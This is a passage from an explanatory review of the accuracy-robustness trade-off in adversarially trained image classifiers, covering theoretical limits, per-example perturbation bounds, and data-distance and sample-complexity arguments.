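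That claim is well supported, but it is not enough to explain the lost accuracy. An ordinary network may use fragile features because they are available, even if robust ones would work just as well. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that for some very similar datasets, ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The dataset of Tsipras and colleagues becomes one of these if p = 1, because the strong feature is then always right and a classifier that uses only that feature has 100% accuracy with or without an attack. A conflict exists only if the robust features of some images indicate the wrong class or no class.

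### Newer proofs

Later work supports the 2018 result. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Javanmard and colleagues described the trade-off exactly for linear settings in 2020, including limits on the accuracy that any algorithm can reach.

In October 2026, Kumano's *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* showed that the unavoidable loss of standard accuracy can also occur in a simplified form of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The networks in the study receive labelled examples of a new task and one unlabelled query, which they must label without changing their parameters. During adversarial training, the attacker alters only the query, within a Euclidean bound. Kumano proved that such a network can have a higher standard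 error than the best possible classifier, even with unlimited training tasks and unlimited examples of each.

The theorem has several conditions:

- Each task has two equally likely classes with normally distributed inputs and opposite means. Tasks differ only by a random rotation.
- The mean is not zero, the inputs vary in every direction, and the attacker's bound is smaller than the length of the mean, so the attacker can't cancel the signal completely.
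- The network has at least r layers, where r is the number of different variances among the directions that carry signal.
- The loss is smooth, decreasing and strictly convex, with bounded derivatives, as the logistic loss is, and training finds its global minimum.

Standard accuracy then falls whenever ε > 0 and r is at least 2. With r = 1 there is no loss.

Accuracy and robustness conflict because the most accurate classifier and the most robust one weight their inputs differently. If direction i has mean μᵢ and variance λᵢ, the most accurate classifier gives it a weight of μᵢ/λᵢ, which can be large even for a weak signal if the variance is small enough. The most robust classifier uses μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ increases with the attacker's bound. Adding τ barely changes the weight of a high-variance direction but greatly reduces the weight of a low-variance one.

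Suppose one direction has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, another has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01, and an attacker can perturb the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5.

| Classifier | Ratio of the two weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 1 : 20 | 98.7% | 1.2% |
| Most robust | 1 : 0.43 | 86.1% | 70.6% |

When the variances are equal (r = 1), adding τ shrinks both weights by the same factor and leaves every prediction unchanged, so no accuracy is lost. The adversarially trained network in Kumano's theorem is as robust as any classifier can be on these tasks. More capacity or data could not restore its standard accuracy without making it less robust.

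Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers on two-class problems made from photographs. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. These results fit the theorem, but its assumptions do not hold for photographs, and limited data or training could produce the same drop.

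Another proof from the same month seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) allow a classifier to divide the inputs in any way, and compare the most robust division with the most accurate one. They assume that the two classes have continuous densities that separate steadily on either side of the boundary between them. They prove that, within any bounded region, the two divisions lie within a constant times √ε of each other, or a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth. Morris and colleagues contrast this with the result of Tsipras and colleagues, which they describe as a result about linear classifiers, although its proof covers every classifier.

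The theorems do not contradict each other. The strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues takes only two values, so it has no continuous density, and their limit applies only once ε reaches 2η. In Kumano's setting, τ falls to zero with ε, and so does the loss of accuracy. All three results therefore allow the conflict to vanish for a small enough bound, but none of them shows whether 8/255 is small enough for CIFAR-10. The constant for smooth boundaries grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the guarantee may be very loose there. The guarantee also concerns distance rather than accuracy, and a small shift in the boundary can greatly reduce accuracy if many images lie close to it.

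### Whether photographs are like the artificial data

The obvious objection is that these distributions were built to produce a conflict. Attacks also affect the class differently in the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues than in photographs. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, separates perturbations that change an input's true class from those that don't. In the dataset, an attacked example of class +1 looks like an unaltered example that almost certainly belongs to class −1, whereas a photograph of a cat altered by 8/255 still looks like a cat. People assigned the photographs' labels and hardly notice such changes, which suggests that an accurate and robust classifier of photographs can exist.

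Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave two answers. First, people make more mistakes than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. Human vision would then be an example of the trade-off. Second, even if a perfect classifier exists, the best current models may owe some of their accuracy to brittle features, which robust training would remove.

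Accepting the second answer means giving up the strong form of the view, since a better model might learn the robust features that current models miss. The first answer would preserve the strong form, but Tsipras and colleagues only suggested it and did not test it. People may also do worse on benchmarks for ordinary reasons, such as not knowing the difference between two breeds of dog.

Critics also point out that in common image datasets, pictures from different classes differ by more than 2ε, but that alone doesn't rule out a conflict. In the artificial dataset with 10,000 weak features, any two examples almost certainly differ by far more than 0.12 in at least one feature, yet the limit still applies to new examples.

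Progress on real datasets is harder to reconcile with the strong form of the view. Bunzel notes that the newest robust models come closer to ordinary accuracy than early ones did, although a gap remains. A limit set by the data and ε does not change when models improve, so something else must have caused part of the early models' loss in accuracy.

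## The view that the uniform bound is at fault

In the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features tolerate the same amount of change in every example. Photographs vary more, with some closely resembling pictures of another class and others looking like nothing else in the dataset. Standard adversarial training still uses the same ε for all of them. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) proposed in *Instance adaptive adversarial training* that this is why robust networks lose standard accuracy. In their view, 8/255 is too large for images close to another class and needlessly small for images far from one.

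### Boxes that reach into another class

Training with a fixed bound pushes the network to give one label to the whole box of permitted images around each training image. Balaji and colleagues illustrate the problem with a CIFAR-10 training image of a bird. At 8/255, the box around it contains images that look like deer. None of these deer are in the training set, so a network can label the entire box "bird" without making a training error, but it will then misclassify similar deer in the test set. Balaji and colleagues contrast the bird with a deer image that has no such neighbours and could keep its label under changes well beyond 8/255. With a uniform bound, the network loses standard accuracy around the bird and is less robust than it could be around the deer.

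If two images from different classes are a distance d apart in the maximum norm, their boxes share at least one image once ε reaches d/2. No classifier can then be robust on both, though one can still classify both unaltered images correctly. Once ε reaches d, each box contains the other original image, so a classifier that is robust on one must misclassify the other. Balaji and colleagues write of overlapping boxes, but their bird example is the second, more serious case. Researchers dispute how often this case occurs among real photographs at ε = 8/255.

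### Four points on a line

A dataset with one input feature shows the conflict. Class A consists of the points −1 and −0.05, class B consists of 0.05 and 1, and ε = 0.1. The classifier predicts A below some threshold and B above it.

With the threshold at 0, the classifier gets all four unaltered points right, but an attacker can move both middle points across the threshold. Standard accuracy is therefore 100% and robust accuracy is 50%. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier gets the point at 0.05 wrong with or without an attack, and an attacker can't move any of the other three points across, so both accuracies are 75%.

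Using a more complicated classifier doesn't avoid this choice. A classifier with 100% standard accuracy must label −0.05 as A and 0.05 as B, and an attacker with a bound of 0.1 can turn either point into the other.

The clean weight α decides between the two thresholds. If the training objective counts errors, the threshold at 0 has a total of

α × 0 + (1 − α) × 0.5,

and the threshold at 0.5 has a total of 0.25 whatever the value of α. The objective therefore favours the threshold at 0 only when α exceeds 0.5. With α = 0, as in the min-max objective, it favours the classifier that gives up on one of the middle points.

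Real training minimises cross-entropy, which changes the outcome somewhat. The results below are for a model flexible enough to assign any probability at any point. For α up to 0.5, the total loss is lowest when the model gives both classes a probability of one half at the two middle points, so it is undecided about them even without an attack. For α above 0.5, the best probability for the correct class at these points is α. At α = 0.8, for example, the model gives the correct class a probability of 80% before the attack and 20% after it.

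If the two middle points have a training bound of 0.04, their boxes run from −0.09 to −0.01 and from 0.01 to 0.09. The boxes no longer overlap, so the threshold at 0 makes no training errors for any α. But an attacker at test time can still perturb these points by up to 0.1, so robust accuracy at 0.1 remains 50%. With the per-example bounds, standard accuracy is 25 points higher and robust accuracy 25 points lower than with the threshold at 0.5.

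Whether that is an improvement depends on the test bound.

| Test bound | Accuracy, threshold at 0 | Accuracy, threshold at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.04 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 25% |

The threshold at 0 is better against very small and very large attacks, because it leaves the outer points as much room as possible on both sides. It is worse against attacks of intermediate size, including those at the bound ε, which the fixed-ε training was meant to protect against.

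So the uniform-bound view is compatible with the view that the data limit what a classifier can do. At ε = 0.1, the limit in this example holds for every classifier, as does the limit of Tsipras and colleagues. The two views disagree about training. If some examples can't be protected at the full ε, trying to protect them anyway may reduce accuracy on nearby examples, while examples that can be protected beyond ε could be trained with a larger bound.

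### Letting each bound follow the network

Nobody knows in advance how far each training image is from another class. Balaji and colleagues therefore adjust each image's bound according to whether the current network withstands an attack on it. They call the method instance adaptive adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it works like this:

1. For the first 5 or 10 epochs (passes through the training set), train with a fixed bound of 8/255. This is the warm-up.
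2. After that, take an image's bound from the previous epoch and run ten-step PGD with a bound 1.9/255 larger. If the network still classifies the image correctly, the larger bound becomes the candidate.
3. If the network fails, repeat the attack at the old bound. If it now succeeds in classifying the image, the old bound is the candidate. Otherwise the candidate is 1.9/255 smaller.
4. Set the new bound to 90% of the old one plus 10% of the candidate.
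5. Attack the image within the new bound and train on the result. If the network misclassifies the unaltered image, train on the unaltered image instead.

An image's bound of 8/255 therefore rises to 8.19/255, falls to 7.81/255, or stays the same. It would take 16 increases in a row to reach 11/255. The smoothing keeps the chance success or failure of one attack from changing a bound much. The warm-up keeps the bounds from shrinking rapidly at the start of training, when the network's predictions are close to random and almost every attack would succeed.

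The bounds on CIFAR-10 averaged about 11/255, with some well above 8/255 and others below it, so weaker attacks on average can't explain the gain in standard accuracy. Balaji and colleagues also examined the images with the smallest and largest bounds. Those with small bounds were often ambiguous to a person, and a perturbation of 16/255 could make them look like another class. Those with large bounds were clear and stayed clear when perturbed. This fits the overlap argument, although the method measures the distance to the network's own decision boundary rather than to real images of another class. A clear image that the network has learned badly will therefore also get a small bound.

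The table compares the method with training at a fixed 8/255. The robust figures are for PGD with 1,000 steps at 8/255, and the wide network is a WideResNet-32-10.

| Data and network | Standard accuracy, fixed | Standard accuracy, adaptive | PGD, fixed | PGD, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 86.85% | 91.34% | 44.84% | 46.54% |
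| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100, wide | 59.58% | 68.80% | 25.49% | 24.36% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the standard accuracy of the adaptive wide network on CIFAR-10 as 90.67%. Ordinary training gave standard accuracies of 94.21% and 95.50% on CIFAR-10, and 74.88% and 79.91% on CIFAR-100. The adaptive bounds thus recovered between 37% and 52% of the lost standard accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the robustness of ResNet-18 fell by 2.8 points out of 19.9, about a seventh, though Balaji and colleagues call the drop on that dataset marginal.

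Because a smaller fixed bound also raises standard accuracy, adaptive networks need to be compared with the whole trade-off curve for fixed bounds. Balaji and colleagues trained networks at every fixed bound from 1/255 to 8/255, and their adaptive networks did better than the resulting curve on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is their best evidence that the uniform bound itself worsens the trade-off. It is not conclusive, because the adaptive networks also trained on unaltered versions of the images they misclassified, while the fixed-bound networks trained only on attacked images.

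Even with adaptive bounds, there is a trade-off between standard accuracy and robustness, and the few warm-up epochs at the start of training also have a large effect on it. Without the warm-up, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 89.62% standard accuracy and 38.08% under PGD, compared with 87.26% and 41.16% with it. For the wide network on CIFAR-100, the warm-up lowered standard accuracy from 75.48% to 68.80% and raised accuracy under PGD from 13.71% to 24.36%.

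Balaji and colleagues compared their method with adversarial training that uses mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, mixup gave 89.47% standard accuracy and 38.49% under PGD, almost exactly the result of adaptive bounds without warm-up, so changing the bounds was not the only way to get that result. With the wide network, though, adaptive bounds without warm-up were clearly better under PGD, at 41.11% compared with 36.44% for mixup, and standard accuracy was nearly the same, at 92.62% compared with 92.57%.

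On ImageNet, the fixed-bound network trained at 16/255, and the adaptive one started there and could lower each bound to no less than 4/255. As in Xie and Yuille's ImageNet experiments, each attack aimed at a randomly chosen class. These are the results for ResNet-50, which reached 75.80% standard accuracy after ordinary training:

| Test bound | Fixed bound | Adaptive bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard accuracy) | 50.99% | 62.71% |
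| 4/255 | 50.89% | 61.52% |
| 8/255 | 49.11% | 54.63% |
| 12/255 | 44.71% | 39.90% |
| 16/255 | 35.82% | 22.72% |

As in the example with four points, the gain on unaltered images comes with a loss at the full bound, here 11.7 points against 13.1. Two larger networks showed the same pattern. On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues compared the method only with a fixed bound of 16/255, and a fixed bound of 8/255 might have produced similar results. The ImageNet results therefore support per-example bounds less strongly than the CIFAR results, for which they also tested smaller fixed bounds.

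### Training at the decision boundary

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) had already arrived at per-example bounds in *MMA Training* by trying to enlarge each image's margin, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it. They proved that lowering the loss at exactly that perturbation increases the margin, provided the step is small enough. Lowering the loss at a fixed ε larger than the margin does not necessarily increase it.

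An update that helps against a fixed-bound attack can still reduce the margin. Suppose that, with perturbations measured in units of 1/255, the best wrong class leads the correct class by s − 4 after the worst perturbation of size s. The network fails once this lead reaches zero, so the margin is 4. Training with a fixed bound of 8 is meant to reduce the lead at s = 8, which is now 4. One update might change the lead to s − 6, and another to (s − 2)/3. Both reduce it to 2 at s = 8, so they count as equal progress against the fixed-bound attack, but the first raises the margin to 6 and the second cuts it to 2.

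This problem doesn't arise when ε is smaller than the margin, because the fixed-bound objective then raises a lower limit on the margin. This objection to the uniform bound is more precise than the overlap argument, and it applies even if no boxes overlap. An image may have a small margin only because the network has not learned it yet.

The rule in max-margin adversarial training, or MMA, follows from the theorem. For each correctly classified image, PGD first attacks within the bound last used for that image. A search along the direction of that perturbation then finds the point where the prediction changes, and the distance to that point, the margin, becomes the image's new bound. The network trains on the image at that point unless the margin already exceeds a chosen limit. Misclassified images get only an ordinary clean loss. Ding and colleagues found that the loss became so flat around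 the images that PGD had trouble finding good perturbations, so they added a clean loss with a weight of one third.

They tracked the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images under Euclidean attacks. After training with a fixed bound of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA. Fixed-bound training had pushed some of the other margins beyond 2.5, further increasing the margins of easy images while leaving many hard ones with almost no protection.

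The gains in accuracy were modest. Ding and colleagues ran 320 attacks in the maximum norm on each CIFAR-10 test image, including some that used perturbations made for other networks, and counted the image as robust only if every attack failed.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound, 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Fixed bound, 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
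| Fixed bound, 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| MMA, limit 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| MMA, limit 20/255 | 86.56% | 46.89% | 16.55% |
| MMA, limit 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |

With a limit of 20/255, MMA beats training with a fixed bound of 8/255 by 1.4 points in standard accuracy and by 0.4 points in accuracy against 8/255 attacks. Its advantage against 16/255 attacks is larger. It is also much less sensitive to its setting. MMA still works with a limit of 32/255, whereas training with a fixed bound of 24/255 produces a network no more accurate than chance. But TRADES, which uses a uniform bound, reached 84.92% standard accuracy and 52.92% against 8/255 attacks in the same tests, and the second figure is well above MMA's.

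Ding and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, using the same bound for every image but raising it steadily from zero over the first 50 epochs. With a final bound of 24/255, standard accuracy was 58.36% instead of 10.90%, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was 41.13% instead of 10.34%. Much of the harm from that large bound therefore came from applying it too early in training, and a schedule shared by all images can remove that part without per-example bounds.

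### Stopping the attack early

In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind TRADES, kept the fixed ε but changed when the attack stops. Ordinary PGD keeps raising the loss after the network has misclassified the image. It can push an image of one class deep into the region of another, while attacks on that other class push images the opposite way. The adversarial images of the two classes then mix, and a network has trouble separating them. Zhang and colleagues call this the cross-over mixture problem.

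Researchers looked for mixing between the classes in a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. In the outputs of one of its later layers, the two classes were clearly separate for unaltered images and heavily mixed after 20 steps of PGD. They mixed much less when PGD stopped at the first misclassification.

Their method, friendly adversarial training, stops PGD a chosen number of steps, τ, after the network first misclassifies the image. Suppose the attack has up to ten steps of 0.8/255, τ = 1, and the network first fails after the third step. PGD takes one more step and stops, having moved each pixel value by at most 3.2/255. An image that the network keeps classifying correctly gets all ten steps and can move by up to 8/255. Every image still has the same formal bound, but the distance the attack uses varies. The method also saves computation, mostly early in training, when attacks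 succeed quickly.

Raising τ steadily lowered standard accuracy, while robust accuracy stopped improving at around τ = 2. This supports the idea that ordinary PGD training loses standard accuracy, without gaining robustness, by using perturbations far beyond the decision boundary. A wide network trained at 8/255 with the method using τ reached 89.34% standard accuracy and 46.13% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 45.80% for Mądry and colleagues' network. With a training bound of 16/255 and the same test bound, it reached 87.00% and 49.86%, so its gain over Mądry and colleagues' network was in robustness.

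Those comparisons overstate the method's advantage, since Mądry and colleagues' figures came from older training settings. With the newer TRADES objective at β = 6, early stopping raised standard accuracy from 84.92% to 86.60% and lowered accuracy under PGD from 56.61% to 55.98%. A bound of 16/255 had the opposite effect, giving 84.39% standard accuracy and 57.12% under PGD. These results look more like two points on a slightly better trade-off curve than evidence for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that robustness need not compromise standard accuracy. All the standard accuracies are also well below that of ordinary training.

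### Softening the labels as well

Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT*, agreed that a uniform bound is harmful but thought that changing the bounds was only part of the remedy. Adversarial training trains the network to give the correct class a probability of 1 even after a large perturbation. If the perturbation brings the image to the boundary between two classes, a good classifier should give each a probability of one half. The answer was the same in the four-point example for small α.

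In their method, customized adversarial training, every image starts with a bound of zero. Each time the image comes up, PGD attacks it with a bound about 1.3/255 larger than its current one. If the attack fails, the larger bound becomes the current one, up to a maximum of 8/255. If it succeeds, the bound stays the same. The same attack supplies the training image, so the search adds almost no computation. In the 2022 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues changed the rule so that a successful attack resets the bound to zero.

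The network's target then depends on the bound εᵢ. The correct label gets a weight of 1 − 10εᵢ, and a random probability distribution over the classes gets the rest. At a bound of 8/255, or 0.031, the random part has a weight of 0.31. With ten classes, the target probability of the correct class then averages about 72%. An image with a bound of zero keeps its full label.

Cheng and colleagues reported very large gains on CIFAR-10 with a wide network at 8/255. They tested the network with PGD and the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which compares the correct class's logit with the highest other logit.

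| Training | Standard accuracy | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.93% | 0% | 0% |
| Customized, cross-entropy loss | 93.48% | 73.38% | 61.88% |
| Customized, with an added logit loss | 89.61% | 73.16% | 71.67% |

The best earlier method in their comparison had 58.56% accuracy under PGD. However, the 11.5-point gap between PGD and C&W in the middle row may mean that the PGD result overstates robustness. Softened labels discourage large differences between logits, which can make an attack on the cross-entropy loss less effective without making the network safer. Cheng and colleagues noticed this pattern and added the logit loss because of it, but they did not use AutoAttack.

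Their own ablation also weakens the case against the uniform bound. Neither per-example bounds alone nor softened labels alone significantly raised robust accuracy over standard adversarial training, but the combination did. Removing the uniform bound therefore does not by itself explain the large robust figures.

In another experiment that bears directly on the overlap argument, they trained a smaller network, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 with three fixed bounds and tested all three resulting models at a bound of 0.01, or about 2.6/255.

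| Training bound | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 69.79% |
| 0.02 | 99.99% | 69.06% |
| 0.03 | 99.16% | 66.04% |

Cheng and colleagues add that the network trained with the largest bound had almost no robust error on the training images at any smaller bound. It could not have fitted those images so well if many of their boxes overlapped. The harm appears on new images. This is consistent with the bird whose box contains unseen deer, but also with the network having too few images to learn from.

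### Bounds from the network's confidence

Searching for each image's bound is unnecessary if the network's output already indicates which images are vulnerable. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, calculate the bound directly as

εᵢ = e^(k·mᵢ) × 8/255,

where mᵢ is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability among the others, and k sets the strength of the adjustment. For a wide network on CIFAR-10 they used k = 0.58. An image with m = 0, on the decision boundary, keeps a bound of 8/255. One with m = 0.5 gets 10.7/255, and the possible range is from about 4.5/255 to 14.3/255.

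Their reasoning concerns the easy images more than the ambiguous ones. For small ε, an attack raises the loss by roughly ε times the size of the gradient. In logistic regression with ‖w‖₁ = 3 and ε = 0.1, the attack raises the loss by about 0.12 if the correct class has a probability of 0.6, but by only about 0.003 if it has a probability of 0.99. The confident example contributes almost nothing to robust training unless its bound is larger. Fakorede and colleagues extend this to deep networks by assuming that a higher loss always comes with a steeper gradient, which need not be true across different images.

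They trained with a fixed bound of 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs and used the formula only after that. The table gives their results for the wide network on CIFAR-10, including those for a second rule explained below.

| Training | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound, 8/255 | 86.21% | 51.92% |
| Margin-weighted, k = 0.58, no warm-up | 84.39% | 53.87% |
| Margin-weighted, k = 0.58, with warm-up | 86.82% | 54.16% |
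| Margin-weighted, k = 0.10, with warm-up | 88.93% | 51.67% |
| Spread-weighted, with warm-up | 86.09% | 54.08% |

With k = 0.58 and the warm-up, the method beats the fixed bound on both measures, by 0.6 points and 2.2 points. This is stronger evidence than the PGD results of the earlier methods because the evaluation used AutoAttack. But without the warm-up, the method's standard accuracy is 1.8 points below the fixed bound's, so the per-example bounds did not produce the gain in standard accuracy.

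The run with k = 0.10 supports the same conclusion. Its bounds are nearly uniform, from 7.2/255 to 8.8/255, yet with the warm-up it has 2.7 points more standard accuracy than the fixed-bound network and almost the same robustness. Raising k from 0.10 to 0.58 lowers standard accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robustness by 2.5 points. Like the gradually rising bound in Ding and colleagues' experiment, the warm-up is a uniform schedule that any network could use.

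The spread-weighted rule replaces mᵢ with a measure of how far the correct class's probability is from those of all the classes. This measure is never negative, so no image gets a bound below 8/255. Under AutoAttack, the rule does almost as well as the margin-weighted one. The extra robustness therefore seems to come mainly from stronger attacks on easy images, and little of it from weaker attacks on ambiguous ones.

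On other datasets, the effect on standard accuracy varied. With ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, margin weighting raised standard accuracy from 48.83% to 51.21% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 17.91% to 19.75%. On SVHN, it lowered standard accuracy from 92.27% to 91.45% and raised robustness from 45.94% to 49.73%.

*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, from April 2026, tests the claim about ambiguous images more directly. Using one-step training with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the researchers sorted each batch of 128 images by the probability of the correct class and divided it into 32 groups of four. They then changed the bound for one group and left the other 124 images at 8/255.

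Lowering the bound to 4/255 for the group of images the network was least confident about raised standard accuracy by 1.06 points, accuracy under PGD by 0.47 and accuracy under C&W by 0.41. The robustness gains are small enough to be chance, but the usual loss of robustness did not appear. Raising the bound to 12/255 for low-confidence images could cause catastrophic overfitting. Raising it for high-confidence images did not, and it made the network slightly more robust, though it sometimes reduced standard accuracy. The researchers attribute the difference to the network already misclassifying most of the low-confidence images, so that strong perturbations reinforce its errors.

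Their full method, distribution-aware dynamic guidance, sets the bound from an image's rank r in the batch, counting from the least confident:

εᵢ = (8 + 2·[tanh(r − 8) − tanh(120 − r)]) / 255.

Tanh changes quickly from −1 to 1 as its argument passes zero. In effect, about eight images in each batch get a bound of 4/255, about eight get 12/255, and the remaining 112 or so keep the usual 8/255. The method also adjusts the labels of images that the network misclassifies after the attack, and adds a penalty on changes in the network's output.

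When the researchers removed the varying bounds and kept the rest of the method, standard accuracy fell from 82.67% to 81.70% and accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 60.44% to 59.54%. The full method beat TDAT, the one-step method it builds on, by 4.1 points under PGD, but by only 0.2 points in standard accuracy and 0.02 points under AutoAttack.

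## The view that limited data, models and training are at fault

Per-example bounds recovered part of the lost accuracy but often reduced robustness. A third explanation is that classifiers that are both accurate and robust at the usual bounds exist, but current training doesn't find them because it uses too few images, too simple a model or an unsuitable procedure.

### Distances between differently labelled images

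No classifier can be robust on two images from different classes that lie within 2ε of each other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether such pairs exist. For every training and test image, they found the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the maximum norm.

| Dataset | Twice the bound used (2ε) | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
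|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differs by 54/255 in at least one pixel value, and their boxes would meet only if the largest difference were 16/255 or less. The bounds for MNIST and Restricted ImageNet (the version with nine groups of animals) are smaller than usual, but the distances between images with different labels also exceed twice the usual bounds of 0.3 and 4/255. Yang and colleagues left out a few faulty images, such as a house number that appears twice in SVHN with different labels. The overlap that Balaji and colleagues described therefore doesn't occur between the labelled images themselves.

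Yang and colleagues then proved that enough distance between classes guarantees that a perfect classifier exists. Suppose any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible image. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer stays correct. This classifier requires knowing every possible image, whereas the ordinary nearest-neighbour method compares an input only with the training images.

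To check that a standard network can represent such a function, they trained one with access to the CIFAR-10 test images. It classified 100.00% of them correctly, and 99.99% under attack at 0.031. The architecture is evidently flexible enough to be robust around those 10,000 images, at least when they are available during training.

### Images outside the dataset

The theorem applies to all possible images, but the measurements cover only those in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this and argued that close pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

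One of their control experiments weakens that argument. When they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distances were still 0.125 between training images and 0.098 between test and training images, well above 0.062. Randomly labelled CIFAR-10 therefore passes the same test, although no classifier can predict random labels for new images. The average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label also hardly changed, from 0.479 with the real labels to 0.476 with random ones. Most CIFAR-10 images are far from all the others, including those of their own class.

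A sample from Tsipras and colleagues' artificial dataset would also pass. Yang and colleagues set that dataset aside because its classes overlap, but the distances between a limited number of examples wouldn't reveal this. Human vision is better evidence that a robust and accurate classifier of photographs exists.

### Smoothness and dropout

The perfect classifier in the theorem comes from a smooth function, one whose output changes only gradually with the input. Yang and colleagues estimated smoothness by searching around each test image for the permitted perturbation with the largest ratio of output change to perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, this ratio averaged 426 for an ordinary network, 26 after PGD training and 13 after TRADES with β = 6. The robust methods produce much smoother networks, but these networks do far worse on new images than on the training images.

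| Training on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy, training images | Standard accuracy, test images | PGD, training images | PGD, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD, α = 0 | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |

This pattern suggests a failure to generalise, so Yang and colleagues added dropout, a common remedy. On SVHN, dropout raised the standard accuracy of TRADES at β = 3 from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, PGD training gained 1.7 points of standard accuracy but lost 0.4 points under attack, while TRADES at β = 6 gained 0.2 points of standard accuracy and 3.7 under attack. The best robust network on CIFAR-10 still had 7.4 points less standard accuracy than an ordinary network with dropout. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off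 comes from current training methods and is not inherent. The dropout results support the claim that training methods cause some of the loss, but they come from single runs and leave most of the CIFAR-10 gap in place.

### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that learning to be robust can take far more examples than learning to be accurate. Each example in their data has d coordinates and belongs to one of two equally common classes, one centred at a point θ and the other at −θ. Each coordinate has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The length of θ is √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size.

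A simple way to learn θ is to multiply each training example by its label (+1 or −1), average the results, and use the average as the weights of a linear classifier. With d = 10,000, σ = 6, ε = 0.25 and every entry of θ equal to 1 or −1, the classifier has approximately the following accuracies.

| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 28% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 69% |
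| 4 | over 99.99% | 97% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

One training example is enough for standard accuracy because the errors in the 10,000 weights mostly cancel when the classifier adds up its weighted inputs. But an attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, where the errors don't cancel. The average absolute weight is about 4.9 after one example, mostly because of noise, and about 2.5 after four.

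A better learning method would not avoid the problem. When σ is a suitable constant times d^(1/4) and θ is random, every method has an expected robust error of almost one half if it has fewer than ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant factor. About ε²√d examples are enough. The number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows with the input dimension d, while standard accuracy still needs only one example.

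The proof uses the best estimate of θ that the training examples allow. With few examples, every entry of this estimate is smaller than ε. The attacker can therefore subtract the estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other, after which the training data no longer helps to tell the classes apart.

The extra examples are not always necessary. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust, but rounding each value to the nearer of +1 and −1 removes any perturbation below 1, and one example is then enough. Adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, with more than 600,000 training images available, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer images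 than robust accuracy.

### How correct examples can make a model worse

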